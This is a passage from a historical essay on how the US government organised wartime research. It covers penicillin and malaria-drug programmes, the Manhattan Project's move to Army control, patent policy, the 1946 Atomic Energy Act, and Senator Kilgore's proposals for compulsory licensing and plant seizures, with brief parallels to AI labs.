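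Britain's chemical industry was fully occupied with the war. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley therefore travelled to the United States that summer to look for manufacturers. They found help at the Department of Agriculture's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose staff knew how to grow mould in quantity. On 7 August Florey met Richards, who promised to do everything possible to speed up production, although his committee's main job was research.

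In late 1941 the committee brought Bush and the Peoria laboratory together with the drug companies Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. The companies were reluctant. Pfizer was unusually well prepared because it had made citric acid since 1923 by deep fermentation, growing mould throughout a tank of liquid instead of on the surface. Even so, the Good Science Project quotes a boardroom complaint that the penicillin mould was "as temperamental as an opera singer" and gave low yields. Patents also offered little incentive, because penicillin was already a known molecule and a company could patent only its process for making it.

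The committee had no money to offer for production. It gave the companies evidence that penicillin worked, found academics to test their samples, and helped them get scarce equipment from the War Production Board, the agency that controlled industrial materials. It also passed technical information between companies while trying to protect their trade secrets. The Peoria laboratory worked on raising yields and found a more productive strain of the mould in a local market. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the companies' heads agreed to pool their efforts. Gross and Sampat attribute the companies' participation to patriotism, reputation and competition.

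Cooperation carried a legal risk because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The committee negotiated waivers, but Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, cites conflicting dates for full protection. The Federal Trade Commission dated it to 7 December 1943, when the War Production Board's chairman signed a plan for collaboration between the companies and the government. According to another history, the companies remained liable until 21 June 1944, but antitrust law never seriously threatened the work. By either date, the companies had been cooperating for about two years, so full protection cannot explain why they started.

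### Trials and mass production

American companies made only enough penicillin in the winter of 1942 to treat about 50 patients, according to Time's *Medicine* section. They agreed to let the committee organise the clinical trials, and gave it the drug free at first and later at cost. A National Research Council panel under Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, then supplied hospitals without charge in return for detailed reports on each patient. By June 1943, 22 groups of doctors were receiving penicillin, and the panel eventually collected reports on more than 10,000 patients. In return for giving up control of a scarce drug, the companies got much more evidence than any of them was likely to gather alone.

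The results created more demand than existing plants could meet. HistoryNet reports that in the spring of 1943 the Army decided to buy 150 million units of penicillin a week, more than the whole industry was then making. The medical committee had little to do with the expansion that followed. The War Production Board contacted 175 potential producers and worked with about 20, chosen mainly for their staff and their experience with fermentation or biological products. The board supplied materials, technical advice and some money, while the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed war factories, helped with construction.

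Most companies still paid for their own plants. Swann, citing the Federal Trade Commission, counts thirteen that did, four whose plants the government fully financed, and two that combined private and federal money. Companies that invested their own money risked being left with worthless plants if chemists found a way to make penicillin without mould. The medical committee was itself sponsoring research into such a method, which reportedly made some companies slower to invest.

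Output rose very quickly once the plants opened. About one million units were enough to treat one patient.

| Date | Monthly output | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1943 | 425 million units | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion units | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion units | Nearly 650,000 |

Gross and Sampat probably misdate the lowest figure, 425 million units a month, to December 1943. HistoryNet puts total output for 1943 at 21 billion units, and it could not have been that high if monthly production had reached only 425 million by the end of the year. Time's *Science* section also reported in 1944 that May's output of 100 billion units was 250 times that of a year earlier, which implies about 400 million in May 1943.

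The price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 to less than $1, which cut the cost of a typical patient's supply from about $200 to less than $10. In 1944 the Army received 85 per cent of American output. According to HistoryNet, the drug was particularly important during and after the Normandy landings that June.

### Contracts without money

The medical committee had at first thought chemical synthesis was the more promising way to make penicillin in quantity. Chemists would have to work out the molecule's structure and then build it from simpler compounds. Several leading companies were already trying this, so the government did not need to pay them to start. The committee offered them unfunded contracts, mainly to settle who could use the resulting patents and to get the companies to share their findings.

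The British and American governments feared that if one company patented a practical synthesis of penicillin, it could control the supply of a vital drug, according to *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021), by the research group Medicines Law & Policy. The British ambassador in Washington warned that a patent holder might "block some important step in production" or charge an extortionate price. One proposal was to put every penicillin patent into a national trust, but the two governments chose to negotiate an agreement instead.

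In October 1943 several company presidents wrote to Richards to suggest contract terms. Swann found that the final contracts included provisions very similar to their proposals. In November Bush asked three chemists to recommend participants, and they seem to have replied within two days. Contracts went to nine companies, including Merck, Pfizer and Squibb, and to Cornell University, the University of Michigan and the Department of Agriculture.

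After the war, an international agreement divided the patent rights among the participating companies and gave the American and British governments free, non-exclusive licences. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* says that the United States in effect used compulsory licensing during the war, forcing companies to license their penicillin patents to the government. In the letters that Swann cites, the process looks more like a negotiation, since the companies suggested much of what they signed. But the government also controlled the companies' access to materials and equipment.

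It is unclear how much public money went into synthesis. Gross and Sampat wrote in 2022 that the contracts with the companies were unfunded, but in 2025 they wrote that the committee had invested "considerable research funds" in the programme. Both statements could be true if the money went to the universities.

At least 1,000 chemists tried to synthesize penicillin, according to John Sheehan, who later succeeded. Merck reported making one form of penicillin in January 1944, and an Oxford group did the same two months later, but nobody developed a process that could compete with fermentation. The government ended the programme once natural penicillin was plentiful. Swann blames the failure on unexpected scientific difficulties, poor exchange of information between the British and American groups, and a shortage of penicillin for experiments.

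The chemistry was probably the biggest obstacle to synthesizing penicillin. Sheehan did not publish a complete synthesis until 1957, so a larger budget or stricter rules on sharing would probably not have produced a factory process by 1945. The wartime research still helped chemists develop improved penicillins in the 1950s by modifying the natural molecule.

### The search for malaria drugs

Quinine, the standard treatment for malaria, came from the bark of the cinchona tree, and Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all the American supply. The main substitute was atabrine, a German drug that American companies also made. Soldiers were reluctant to take it because of side effects such as discoloured skin and stomach trouble. The committee paid for research into whether the drug itself or the American manufacturing process caused these problems, and began looking for alternatives.

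In *War and Disease*, a review of Leo Slater's history of the malaria programme, Tognotti (2009) compares the programme's importance for biomedical research to that of the Manhattan Project for physics. Universities and companies supplied or synthesised compounds, which other laboratories tested in animals. The programme covered more than 14,000 compounds this way but tested only 80 in people. A board with members from the medical committee, the National Research Council, the Army and the Navy set priorities and arranged field trials.

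A central office, the Survey of Antimalarial Drugs, catalogued compounds and sent out reports on them so that the many laboratories involved would know which ones others had already tried. A company that submitted a promising chemical could show its competitors where to look for a profitable drug, so the Survey let companies submit some information in confidence.

These rules caused a serious dispute. William Mansfield Clark, who led the malaria programme, strongly favoured protecting the companies' interests, while Bush and Richards wanted wider disclosure. Clark's approach probably brought in more compounds, but a chemist might not learn about a result that could have improved the next experiment. The central office could reduce duplication by guiding laboratories towards untested compounds, but it could not give every chemist the full data.

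Many of the companies never signed a formal contract. Slater suggests they may have disliked the short-form patent clause, which let the government decide who owned an invention. They still contributed, and the Survey's final publication covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions. This suggests that some companies cared more about confidentiality than research funding, although the surviving totals do not show how many useful compounds they held back.

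Some of the medical committee's contracts paid for tests on prisoners and people in institutions that would not be allowed today. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* lists malaria treatments among the medical advances that came from unethical research on incarcerated people. It says researchers often coerced and manipulated prisoners into taking part, including through excessive payments and the prospect of early parole.

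The search for new malaria drugs had little effect on the war. Chloroquine, its most important product, became a major treatment only afterwards. Research on atabrine was much more useful during the war. In 1943 it showed that the drug was safe and effective for soldiers, and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered them to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

Gross and Sampat also report that American forces lost about as many men to disease as to injury in the First World War, but 7 to disease for every 100 to injury in the Second. The comparison exaggerates what wartime research achieved, because the earlier figure includes deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic.

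### What the government could offer instead of money

The OSRD could redirect MIT's radar programme or stop paying for it. It lacked that power over drug companies that paid for their own research, and a government faces the same difficulty with AI labs that fund themselves. The medical committee could still offer companies things they needed, such as clinical trials, help with equipment and their competitors' technical results. These gave it some influence, but companies could weigh them against the value of their secrets. The committee therefore got more cooperation on natural penicillin, where patents were worth little, than on malaria, where a company's next compound might be a valuable drug.

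Apart from its research contracts, the government controlled materials through the War Production Board, and the Army bought most of the penicillin. Companies could expect a large market even though the government had paid for little of their research. The committee's success in persuading them is therefore not good evidence that persuasion alone would have been enough.

The government still bargained with companies over patents even when it paid for the research. In the 1950s, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare funded cancer-drug research at leading companies and let them keep the patents. According to the U.S. Senate's *Preliminary Report on Patent Practices of the Dept of HEW* (1959), the Surgeon General could require the companies to license those inventions royalty-free if the public needed them.

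## The atomic bomb moves from research contracts to the Army, 1940–1946

The OSRD ran its radar and medical research until the end of the war, but in the spring of 1943 it handed its nuclear fission research to the Army. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus. In uranium it releases energy and neutrons, and the neutrons can split more atoms in a chain reaction. The fission programme began like the others, with small contracts to universities. It ended with huge government-owned plants, and in 1946 Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly, which it never did with radar.

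### From $6,000 to a presidential decision

After the discovery of fission in December 1938, physicists asked the Army and Navy to pay for research and got nothing. In October 1939 Albert Einstein, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and the economist Alexander Sachs persuaded Roosevelt to set up a Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, Briggs made the first allocation in February 1940, giving $6,000 of Army and Navy money to Columbia University, where Enrico Fermi was studying chain reactions.

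The NDRC took over the committee in June 1940, so the committee no longer depended on the Army and Navy for funds. Bush removed its military members and added five scientists. He kept foreign-born physicists off the committee in deference to the services, although Szilard and other émigrés had started the work.

The NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use in the near future. According to Gross and Sampat, the leaders asked a group of physicists outside the programme to review it. The reviewers recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but expected useful results to take years. Briggs then asked for three times as much money and more than a dozen new contracts. The programme still cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

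British scientists were more confident. In 1941 their MAUD Committee concluded that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb. *Industrializing a small field*, a 2026 essay on AI safety that cites Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, says that Briggs locked the British findings in his safe without showing them to his committee. Mark Oliphant, whose physics department at Birmingham had produced the cavity magnetron, flew to the United States and pressed American scientists to act.

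Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research and development into production without further permission. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* adds that Roosevelt let him discuss construction with the Army. Bush therefore had the Army in mind as the builder two months before Pearl Harbor.

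In November a committee under Arthur Compton, a Chicago physicist and Karl Compton's brother, broadly confirmed the British conclusions. It estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush moved the programme from the NDRC to his own direct control, with Conant supervising. Arthur Compton, Harold Urey of Columbia and Ernest Lawrence of the University of California ran the research, while a planning board of engineers prepared for pilot plants.

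### Five ways to make the explosive

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically almost identical, so engineers had to separate the two by their small difference in weight. They could spin uranium gas in a centrifuge, push it through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), or bend the paths of charged uranium atoms with a magnet.

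The other two methods made plutonium, a different explosive. In a pile, an early nuclear reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons from the chain reaction and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract. A pile needs a material that slows the neutrons, and one design used graphite while the other used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

Some arithmetic shows why these methods needed such large plants. In gaseous diffusion, lighter molecules pass through the barrier slightly faster. The molecular weights of the two kinds of uranium gas are 349 and 352, so the best possible improvement at each stage is:

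increase in the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 = √(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Each stage thus raises the ratio by less than half of one per cent. Going from 0.7 per cent uranium-235 to 90 per cent means multiplying the ratio by about 1,240, which takes at least 1,660 stages in a row (1.0043¹⁶⁶⁰ ≈ 1,240). Real barriers perform less well, and by late 1942 engineers were planning a plant with 4,600 units.

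The OSRD paid for work on all five methods. By early February 1942 it had ten fission contracts worth a little over $1 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, and both figures nearly doubled within a month. Conant hoped one method would prove the most promising by July, but in May he reported that all five were still about equally likely to succeed and nearly ready for pilot plants. Taking them all to production would require committing $500 million, almost as much as the OSRD spent during the entire war.

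Conant feared that dropping any of the five could cause a serious delay, and he thought Germany might be ahead. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account, Conant saw virtually no limit to what the country should spend on atomic bombs if they would decide the war, but he was troubled that nobody yet knew how powerful they would be.

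Compton's group in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The experiment proved the principle, but Gross and Sampat note that the pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

The OSRD signed more than 100 fission contracts with nearly 50 contractors, for a total of $19 million. The Department of Energy gives a lower figure, $15.1 million in appropriations under the NDRC and OSRD together. The difference may be commitments in the contracts that the Army paid after taking them over. The OSRD had spent $28 million on radar by April 1943, so fission was already one of its larger programmes.

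### Why Bush handed the work to the Army

Bush planned the transfer himself. On 16 December 1941 he told Vice President Henry Wallace and Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the OSRD should build pilot plants, at a cost of four or five million dollars, and that the Army should take over for full-scale construction. In March 1942 he suggested to Roosevelt bringing the Army in that summer. Roosevelt approved a detailed plan in June, and the Army told the Corps of Engineers, its construction branch, to form a new district for the work. The Manhattan Project took its name from the district's first headquarters, in New York.

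The June plan split the work between the Corps and the OSRD. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the Corps received about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget for engineering design, materials and sites. The OSRD kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. In September, Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge of the Army's part, under a Military Policy Committee that Bush chaired.

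The amount of construction was the clearest reason for bringing in the Army. In December 1942 Bush's committee estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, nearly three times the OSRD's budget for that year. Its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942, National Security Archive) put the cost of the diffusion plant at $150 million and the plutonium plant at $100 million. The engineers planned to design and build the full diffusion plant without waiting for results from a ten-stage trial plant. The OSRD had never managed construction on this scale, whereas the Corps of Engineers was already building camps and factories across the country.

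The Army could also pay for the work quietly. By December the Corps had made $85 million available from construction funds it already controlled. Bush's committee asked for authority to sign contracts exceeding those funds, with Congress to supply another $315 million in 1943.

Besides money, the project needed steel, copper and machine tools, which the War Production Board rationed among thousands of military orders. Factories had to fill orders by priority rating. According to the Army's own history of the subject (Manhattan District, 1947), the project first received an AA-3 rating in July 1942, on a par with other war construction. Officials kept the overall rating ordinary partly to avoid drawing attention to the project. In September they let the district give individual orders an AAA rating, which took precedence over nearly everything else. The project also saved copper by using silver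 instead.

The Manhattan District had fought for this priority, so it is unsurprising that its history calls the priority indispensable. But Bush's committee had reached much the same view before the plants existed, warning that delays in getting materials might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime weapon. The law did not require Army control, since a civilian agency could also obtain high ratings. The Army was better placed to win disputes over materials, however, because the project's main competitors were other Army and Navy programmes.

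Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the transfer. According to Atomic Archive, the need for security suggested putting the work under one of the armed forces. But the OSRD had kept the proximity fuze secret well enough, and MIT's radar laboratory had thousands of employees. Starting in 1942, however, the project had to buy land, hire tens of thousands of workers and place enormous orders without explaining them, and the Army could hide such activity among its other construction work. The OSRD still helped with concealment after the transfer by signing several contracts for the Manhattan District when the Army wanted to hide its interest in a subject.

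These reasons explain why the Army built the plants, but not why it also took over the research. With radar, the services bought the sets while the OSRD kept the laboratory. The June 1942 plan divided fission work similarly, but the arrangement lasted less than a year.

Research and engineering were hard to keep apart because the engineers were designing plants around science that the universities had not finished. The estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed rose from 5–10 kilograms in June 1942 to about 25 by December, and the size of the plants changed with it. Bush's committee wrote that December that the project had been mainly research until recently but now had to apply the results. Gross and Sampat, citing the historian Richard Hewlett, write that Groves immediately turned the OSRD's research groups into "an engineering and production effort".

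The OSRD's formal role ended on 1 May 1943, according to the Smyth Report, though the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the transfer of contracts to 31 March. Bush kept his influence as chairman of the Military Policy Committee, and Conant and Tolman became Groves's scientific advisers.

### Taking control through patents

The government also wanted to control atomic inventions after the war. The OSRD's first fission contracts used the long-form patent clause, so a company could have patented its inventions and used the patents to control a future atomic power industry. According to the Manhattan District's internal history of the patent programme (1946), Roosevelt ordered in the summer of 1942 that the government control as much of the project as possible through patents.

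Officials renegotiated these contracts into short-form ones and made the change retroactive to each contract's start date, so a contractor could lose rights to inventions it had already made. The Manhattan District was still renegotiating some contracts at the end of 1946.

The short form suited university research, but the Army also needed companies with decades of experience in pumps, chemicals and electrical equipment, so the Army wrote new clauses that separated atomic uses of an invention from all other uses.

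| Type of contract | Government's rights | Contractor's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goods, or goods made to the Army's design | No claim to the contractor's inventions | Kept its inventions |
| Production with some development | Controlled ownership, with a licence for every use | At least the sole commercial licence outside the atomic field |
| Production with substantial research | Controlled ownership | At least a non-exclusive licence outside the atomic field |
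| Research | Decided who owned each invention | None guaranteed |

Suppose a pump manufacturer adapts one of its pumps for the diffusion plant and invents a better seal. Under the clause for production with some development, the government takes the patent and decides who may use the seal to separate uranium. The company can still sell pumps with the new seal to refrigerator makers, and it alone can license other companies to sell them. Under the OSRD's original long form, the company would have owned the patent and could have charged a future atomic power company for using the seal.

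This bargain was more precise than either of the OSRD's clauses. It gave the government the rights it cared about and left the company most of the value in its existing business. The Army still made exceptions. General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project. It later accepted the standard clauses in the contracts where it had insisted on this, but the Army kept using General Electric's version for some large production orders.

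DuPont, by contrast, insisted on keeping no patent rights in its contract to build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, and refused any duty to report inventions. It accepted the standard clauses in its other contracts with the project. The Hanford terms do not prove that companies in general were happy to give up patents, because DuPont had unusual reasons for not wanting to profit from the bomb.

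The government also bought or received rights from individuals. All members of the Uranium Committee assigned their inventions to the government without payment. Szilard, who had filed a patent on the chain reaction before the American project began, wanted compensation and fought the government over it, according to WVIA (2008). By the end of 1946 the Patent Division had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications. The OSRD counted nearly 8,000 inventions from its entire programme, although the two totals probably overlap.

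A patent normally publishes the invention, but a wartime law let the Commissioner of Patents order an applicant to keep it secret. The government could therefore file an application and establish its claim without revealing the invention. At a hearing in February 1946, officials confirmed that they had filed applications on the bomb itself (Picker 2014).

The historian Alex Wellerstein told WVIA that the government was seeking "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". In *Patenting the bomb*, he describes the patent programme as an improvised attempt at legal control. Although a patent could stop an American company from selling reactors without permission, it could not prevent a foreign government from building a bomb.

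### Contractors in government plants

The Manhattan Project relied on contractors as heavily as the OSRD did. At the end of 1946 the Patent Division was administering 1,390 contracts and 1,034 subcontracts. Yet the project's name has become shorthand for a crash programme run by the state, including in calls for one in AI.

The University of California ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. DuPont built and ran Hanford. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a subsidiary of Union Carbide operated the diffusion plant, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak operated the electromagnetic one. All were government-owned and contractor-operated, like DuPont's gunpowder works of 1918.

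The arrangement arose because only the government would buy uranium-235 or plutonium during the war, so no company had reason to pay for a plant, but the companies had the experienced managers and engineers that the Army lacked. In November 1942, a committee of engineers reviewing the project recommended giving experienced operating companies full responsibility and matching authority for each plant. Three of the four who carried out the review worked for DuPont, so they were not neutral about the value of industrial management. Still, the Army had already reached the same view and was looking for operators.

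Companies could also set conditions. DuPont knew little about nuclear physics, and no insurer could price the hazards it faced. Bush's committee told Roosevelt that there was a very slight chance of an accident causing "the complete destruction of life within a large area". The committee also expected injury claims many years later that would be hard to disprove. It recommended that the government pay for all the work, cover every loss and defend any lawsuits. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and planned to leave the business after the war. In the 1930s a Senate investigation had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War, and it did not want to face the charge again. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946.

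The scientists had bargaining power too. Groves and Conant at first planned to make the Los Alamos researchers Army officers, as the services had done with many scientists in 1918. The plan drew objections from several physicists whom Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted to recruit. The laboratory opened with civilian researchers employed by the university, and the Army never carried out the plan.

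DuPont, Union Carbide and General Electric each agreed to work on the Manhattan Project and kept their own factories, shareholders and management, so the project was not a takeover of private firms. The government did force families to sell their farms at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It also controlled contractors much more closely than the OSRD controlled MIT. Groves could decide where a laboratory worked, whom it could talk to and which problem came first.

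The project cost the Army $2.2 billion, more than five times what Bush's committee had estimated in December 1942. The OSRD's $19 million in contracts was less than one cent for each dollar the Army spent, compared with about 3 cents for the shell fuze and 8 cents for MIT's radar. But much of the bomb's research took place after the transfer to the Army, so the bomb's figure understates how much research it needed.

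### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The wartime contracts gave the government the plants and most of the patents, but they did not stop anyone else from entering the field. In October 1945 the War Department proposed the May–Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful commission on which military officers could serve. Bush and Conant supported it, but many of the project's younger scientists feared permanent military control and lobbied against it. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

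The Atomic Energy Act put the field under an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission became the only lawful owner of uranium-235, plutonium and other fissionable material, and of any plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who mined uranium needed a licence from the Commission to transfer the ore. The Act also banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It cancelled existing patents of that kind and promised their owners compensation. For other atomic inventions, the Commission could require patent owners to grant licences.

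The Act also made a category of information, "restricted data", secret by default. It covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory without government money, unless the Commission released it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

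The Act created a state monopoly in law, which the Manhattan Project had not been. Before the Act, a company could in principle have built its own reactor if it could get the uranium. Afterwards it could not own a reactor large enough to supply material for a bomb, or the fuel inside it. The Commission could still hire companies and universities to do the work, and when it took over the Army's programme at the end of 1946 it kept the Army's contractors, including the University of California at Los Alamos, Union Carbide at Oak Ridge and General Electric at Hanford. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, so the strictest version of the monopoly lasted eight years.

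### Why the government treated radar and the bomb differently

Both technologies began with university physicists under NDRC contracts, and both became industries worth billions of dollars.

| | Radar | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of facilities | MIT and the government for the main laboratory; mostly companies for the factories | The government for the main laboratories and plants |
| Chain of command | Bush, an NDRC division and MIT for research; Army and Navy buyers for production | The president, a small policy group and General Groves for both |
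| Patents | Government control at MIT; company ownership under most industrial contracts | Government control of atomic uses; companies often kept other uses |
| Secrecy | Classified, but thousands of operators and many companies had to understand it | Most workers did not know what they were making |
| Cost | About $100 million for research at MIT; more than $3 billion for equipment | $19 million in OSRD contracts; $2.2 billion under the Army |
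| Number of products | More than 100 systems with MIT's support | Two bomb designs |
| Customer | American and Allied forces, then also shipping and airlines | The US government |
| After the war | MIT's laboratory closed; companies continued to make radar | A government monopoly under a civilian commission |

The military spent more on radar than on the bomb, so total cost does not explain the difference. But it could buy radar one order at a time, and each set was useful as soon as it left the factory. The services could cancel a bad design without losing the others. A half-built diffusion plant produced nothing of military value. The government had to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a few sites before anyone knew whether they would work, which favoured a single commander who could obtain land, materials and labour for all of them.

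The government owned the plants because bomb material had no other customers. Most penicillin companies paid for their own plants because they expected to sell the drug in peacetime, and radio manufacturers could hope for civilian business from radar. The need for an early commitment and the lack of private buyers account well for the Army's role in 1942, but not for the law of 1946. The government had also owned gunpowder plants in both world wars, and it never made gunpowder a state monopoly.

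The best explanation for the monopoly is that civilian and military uses of atomic energy were hard to separate. In December 1942 Bush's committee told Roosevelt that a power-producing pile would inevitably also make plutonium, and that peacetime control had therefore become a serious problem. A company that owned a power station would also have owned the raw material for a bomb that could destroy a city. The committee raised this concern before Los Alamos opened, so the concern was not simply a reaction to Hiroshima. Radar also had civilian and military uses, but an airline's radar set posed no comparable danger.

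Secrecy alone would not have led to a monopoly. The proximity fuze was one of the war's most closely guarded weapons, yet companies made it under contract and Congress passed no special law to control it. Atomic energy was also easier to control than radar because it depended on uranium ore and a few enormous plants. By late 1942, Bush's committee reported that the government already had enough ore. Radar used parts that any large radio company could make, and by 1945 dozens of companies knew how to assemble them.

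## The campaign for stronger state powers and the end of the OSRD, 1942–1950

Bush's contracts left companies and scientists free to refuse war work. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, thought a country at war should not have to bargain for their help. In August 1942 he proposed an agency that could draft scientists and force patent owners to license their patents to competitors. His wartime bills never came to a vote, but the argument over them continued until 1950 and influenced what replaced the OSRD.

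Kilgore was a small-town lawyer and an ally of organised labour who, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Changed Partnership*, admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science. His main concern was economic power. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Whose Drugs Are These?*, he thought war research went disproportionately to large firms with little incentive to solve urgent problems quickly, while small businesses and independent inventors sat idle. He also worried that big companies were using patents to limit production by others.

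### What Kilgore's bills would have allowed

The 1942 bill would have created an Office of Technological Mobilization to take a census of scientific and technical personnel, draft those it needed, share technical information, and pay for research and production. Its most controversial clause, quoted in Corry's *Compulsory Licensing of Patents* (1958), would have let the office compel the licensing of "all patents, secret processes, and special technical information" for reasonable compensation, which the office would set subject to court review. Because patents are already public, the clause would have gone well beyond patent law by making companies share manufacturing methods they had kept secret.

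The bill was vaguer about facilities. The same clause required the office to take "similar vigorous action" against all other obstructions to efficient war production, and a laboratory or factory that refused to cooperate might have counted as one. At the hearings, Kilgore asked a witness about a narrower power, which would let the government direct the manufacture of a patented article if the inventor would not cooperate, without taking ownership of the patent. He admitted that this part of the bill was not well drafted.

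In February 1943 he introduced a second bill, which dropped general compulsory licensing. Its Office of Scientific and Technical Mobilization would have held the exclusive right to use and license inventions from research to which the government had contributed any money, credit, facilities or staff since 27 May 1941, when Roosevelt declared an unlimited national emergency. The office could license other users only if it found that this would not promote a monopoly.

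Under the first bill, a competitor could have obtained licences for the radio company's vibration-proof tube, the glass seal the company had patented in 1935, and any secret method of making the glass, but the company would have been paid for all three. Under the second, the company would have kept the seal, but the office would have controlled the tube, and the company would have needed a licence to make it. The second bill set no minimum for the government's contribution, so lending an aircraft for testing might have been enough to give the office control. It also applied to work already under way, which would have overridden the long-form clauses that companies had insisted on before signing.

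### Supporters and opponents

The shipbuilder Henry Kaiser and the head of the railway trainmen's union both supported compulsory licensing at the 1942 hearings. A representative of Chicago's engineering societies also supported it, if the law included safeguards. TIME reported that an association of 73 engineering colleges, formed to take part in war research, endorsed the bill. In 1943 Vice President Wallace argued that every business should have access to patents developed at government expense. Thurman Arnold, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that non-exclusive licences would help small firms.

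The armed services opposed the new agency. Major General Oliver Echols, who was responsible for the Army Air Forces' equipment, told the subcommittee that a central research office with such vast powers would harm the war effort. Jerome Hunsaker, Bush's successor as chairman of the NACA, objected to its power over patents. The Manufacturing Chemists' Association pointed out that the Army, the Navy and the War Production Board had all told Congress that patents were not seriously impeding war production.

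If that was true, the 1942 bill's strongest power would have solved a minor problem. But industry was divided. Zay Jeffries, chairman of the toolmaking company Carboloy, testified that year on another bill, which would have let the president license patents needed for the war. Corry quotes him as willing to let the president seize any patent for war production, because negotiating compensation took time.

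Some scientists welcomed the prospect of more money, while others expected officials to interfere in their research. Bush replied to Kilgore in an open letter, reprinted in *Science* in 1943, that warned against throwing a "monkey wrench" into machinery that was working well. He asked Congress to postpone any radical change in patent policy until after the war, but conceded that the country had no fully adequate way of managing such patents for the public's benefit. The OSRD's record by then made his argument about timing persuasive, but it did not resolve Kilgore's complaint about the firms and inventors the agency had left out.

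### Complaints about the favoured few

That complaint had some basis, since MIT and Caltech alone received about 40 per cent of the OSRD's contract money. Gross and Sampat found that ten states accounted for 90 per cent of spending on both weapons and medicine. The agency argued that speed came first, which is convincing for 1940 and 1941. By 1944 there had been time to equip other laboratories, but the large ones already had the experience and the staff.

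The OSRD spread its work more widely among scientists than among institutions, since its central laboratories recruited from across the country. But a small college that lent its physicist to MIT lost a teacher and received none of the contract's overhead payments.

The Naval Research Laboratory objected for a different reason. Its director, Admiral Harold Bowen, wanted the Navy to control naval research and saw Bush's committee as an intruder. In 1941 the Secretary of the Navy had a new coordinator of research deal with Bush's agency, which reduced Bowen's influence. Admiral Julius Furer, who was coordinator for most of the war, later claimed that very few people in the services had known what weapons science could offer. Owens, in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, thinks Furer exaggerated only slightly. But friction between the Navy and civilian experts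 continued, and Owens recommends a study by Montgomery Meigs on how it slowed the campaign against German submarines.

### The power to seize plants

The government could already take over private plants, a more drastic power than any Kilgore clearly proposed. The Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940, which created the draft, also let the president place compulsory orders with manufacturers at a fair price and seize the plants of companies that refused. A law of October 1941 let him requisition machinery and materials needed for defence. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto, extending the power of seizure to plants and mines where labour disputes threatened war production.

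Roosevelt and Truman ordered several dozen seizures. Most followed strikes or a company's refusal to accept a ruling in a labour dispute, and only a few followed bad management or a failure to deliver.

| Date | Business | Reason for seizure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1941 | North American Aviation's plant in California | Strike |
| April 1942 | Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker | Poor management and late deliveries to the Navy |
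| May 1943 | Coal mines across the country | Strike |
| December 1943 | Western Electric's plant in Baltimore | Strike by white workers who wanted segregated toilets |
| April 1944 | Montgomery Ward, a retailer | The company defied the War Labor Board |

Sometimes a threat was enough, as in the spring of 1941, when a long strike at the machinery maker Allis-Chalmers ended after the government hinted that it might send troops.

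In a typical seizure, an officer or official took charge while most of the managers and workers carried on working. The owners kept ownership of their property and regained control once the trouble was over. This suited a factory or mine whose staff already knew what to produce, but even there it had limits, as when the coal miners went on strike again in June 1943 while the government held the mines.

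None of the seizures in the table tested Robert Patterson's view that the government could not compel productive research. Western Electric was the OSRD's largest industrial contractor, but the Army seized its Baltimore plant to restart production, not to direct its research.

The government could draft individual scientists, but the OSRD used its influence mainly to keep them out of the Army. An OSRD office handled deferments for the agency's staff and its contractors' employees. In January 1944 Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law that would let the government assign civilians to war jobs, but Congress never passed one.

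### Planning for peace

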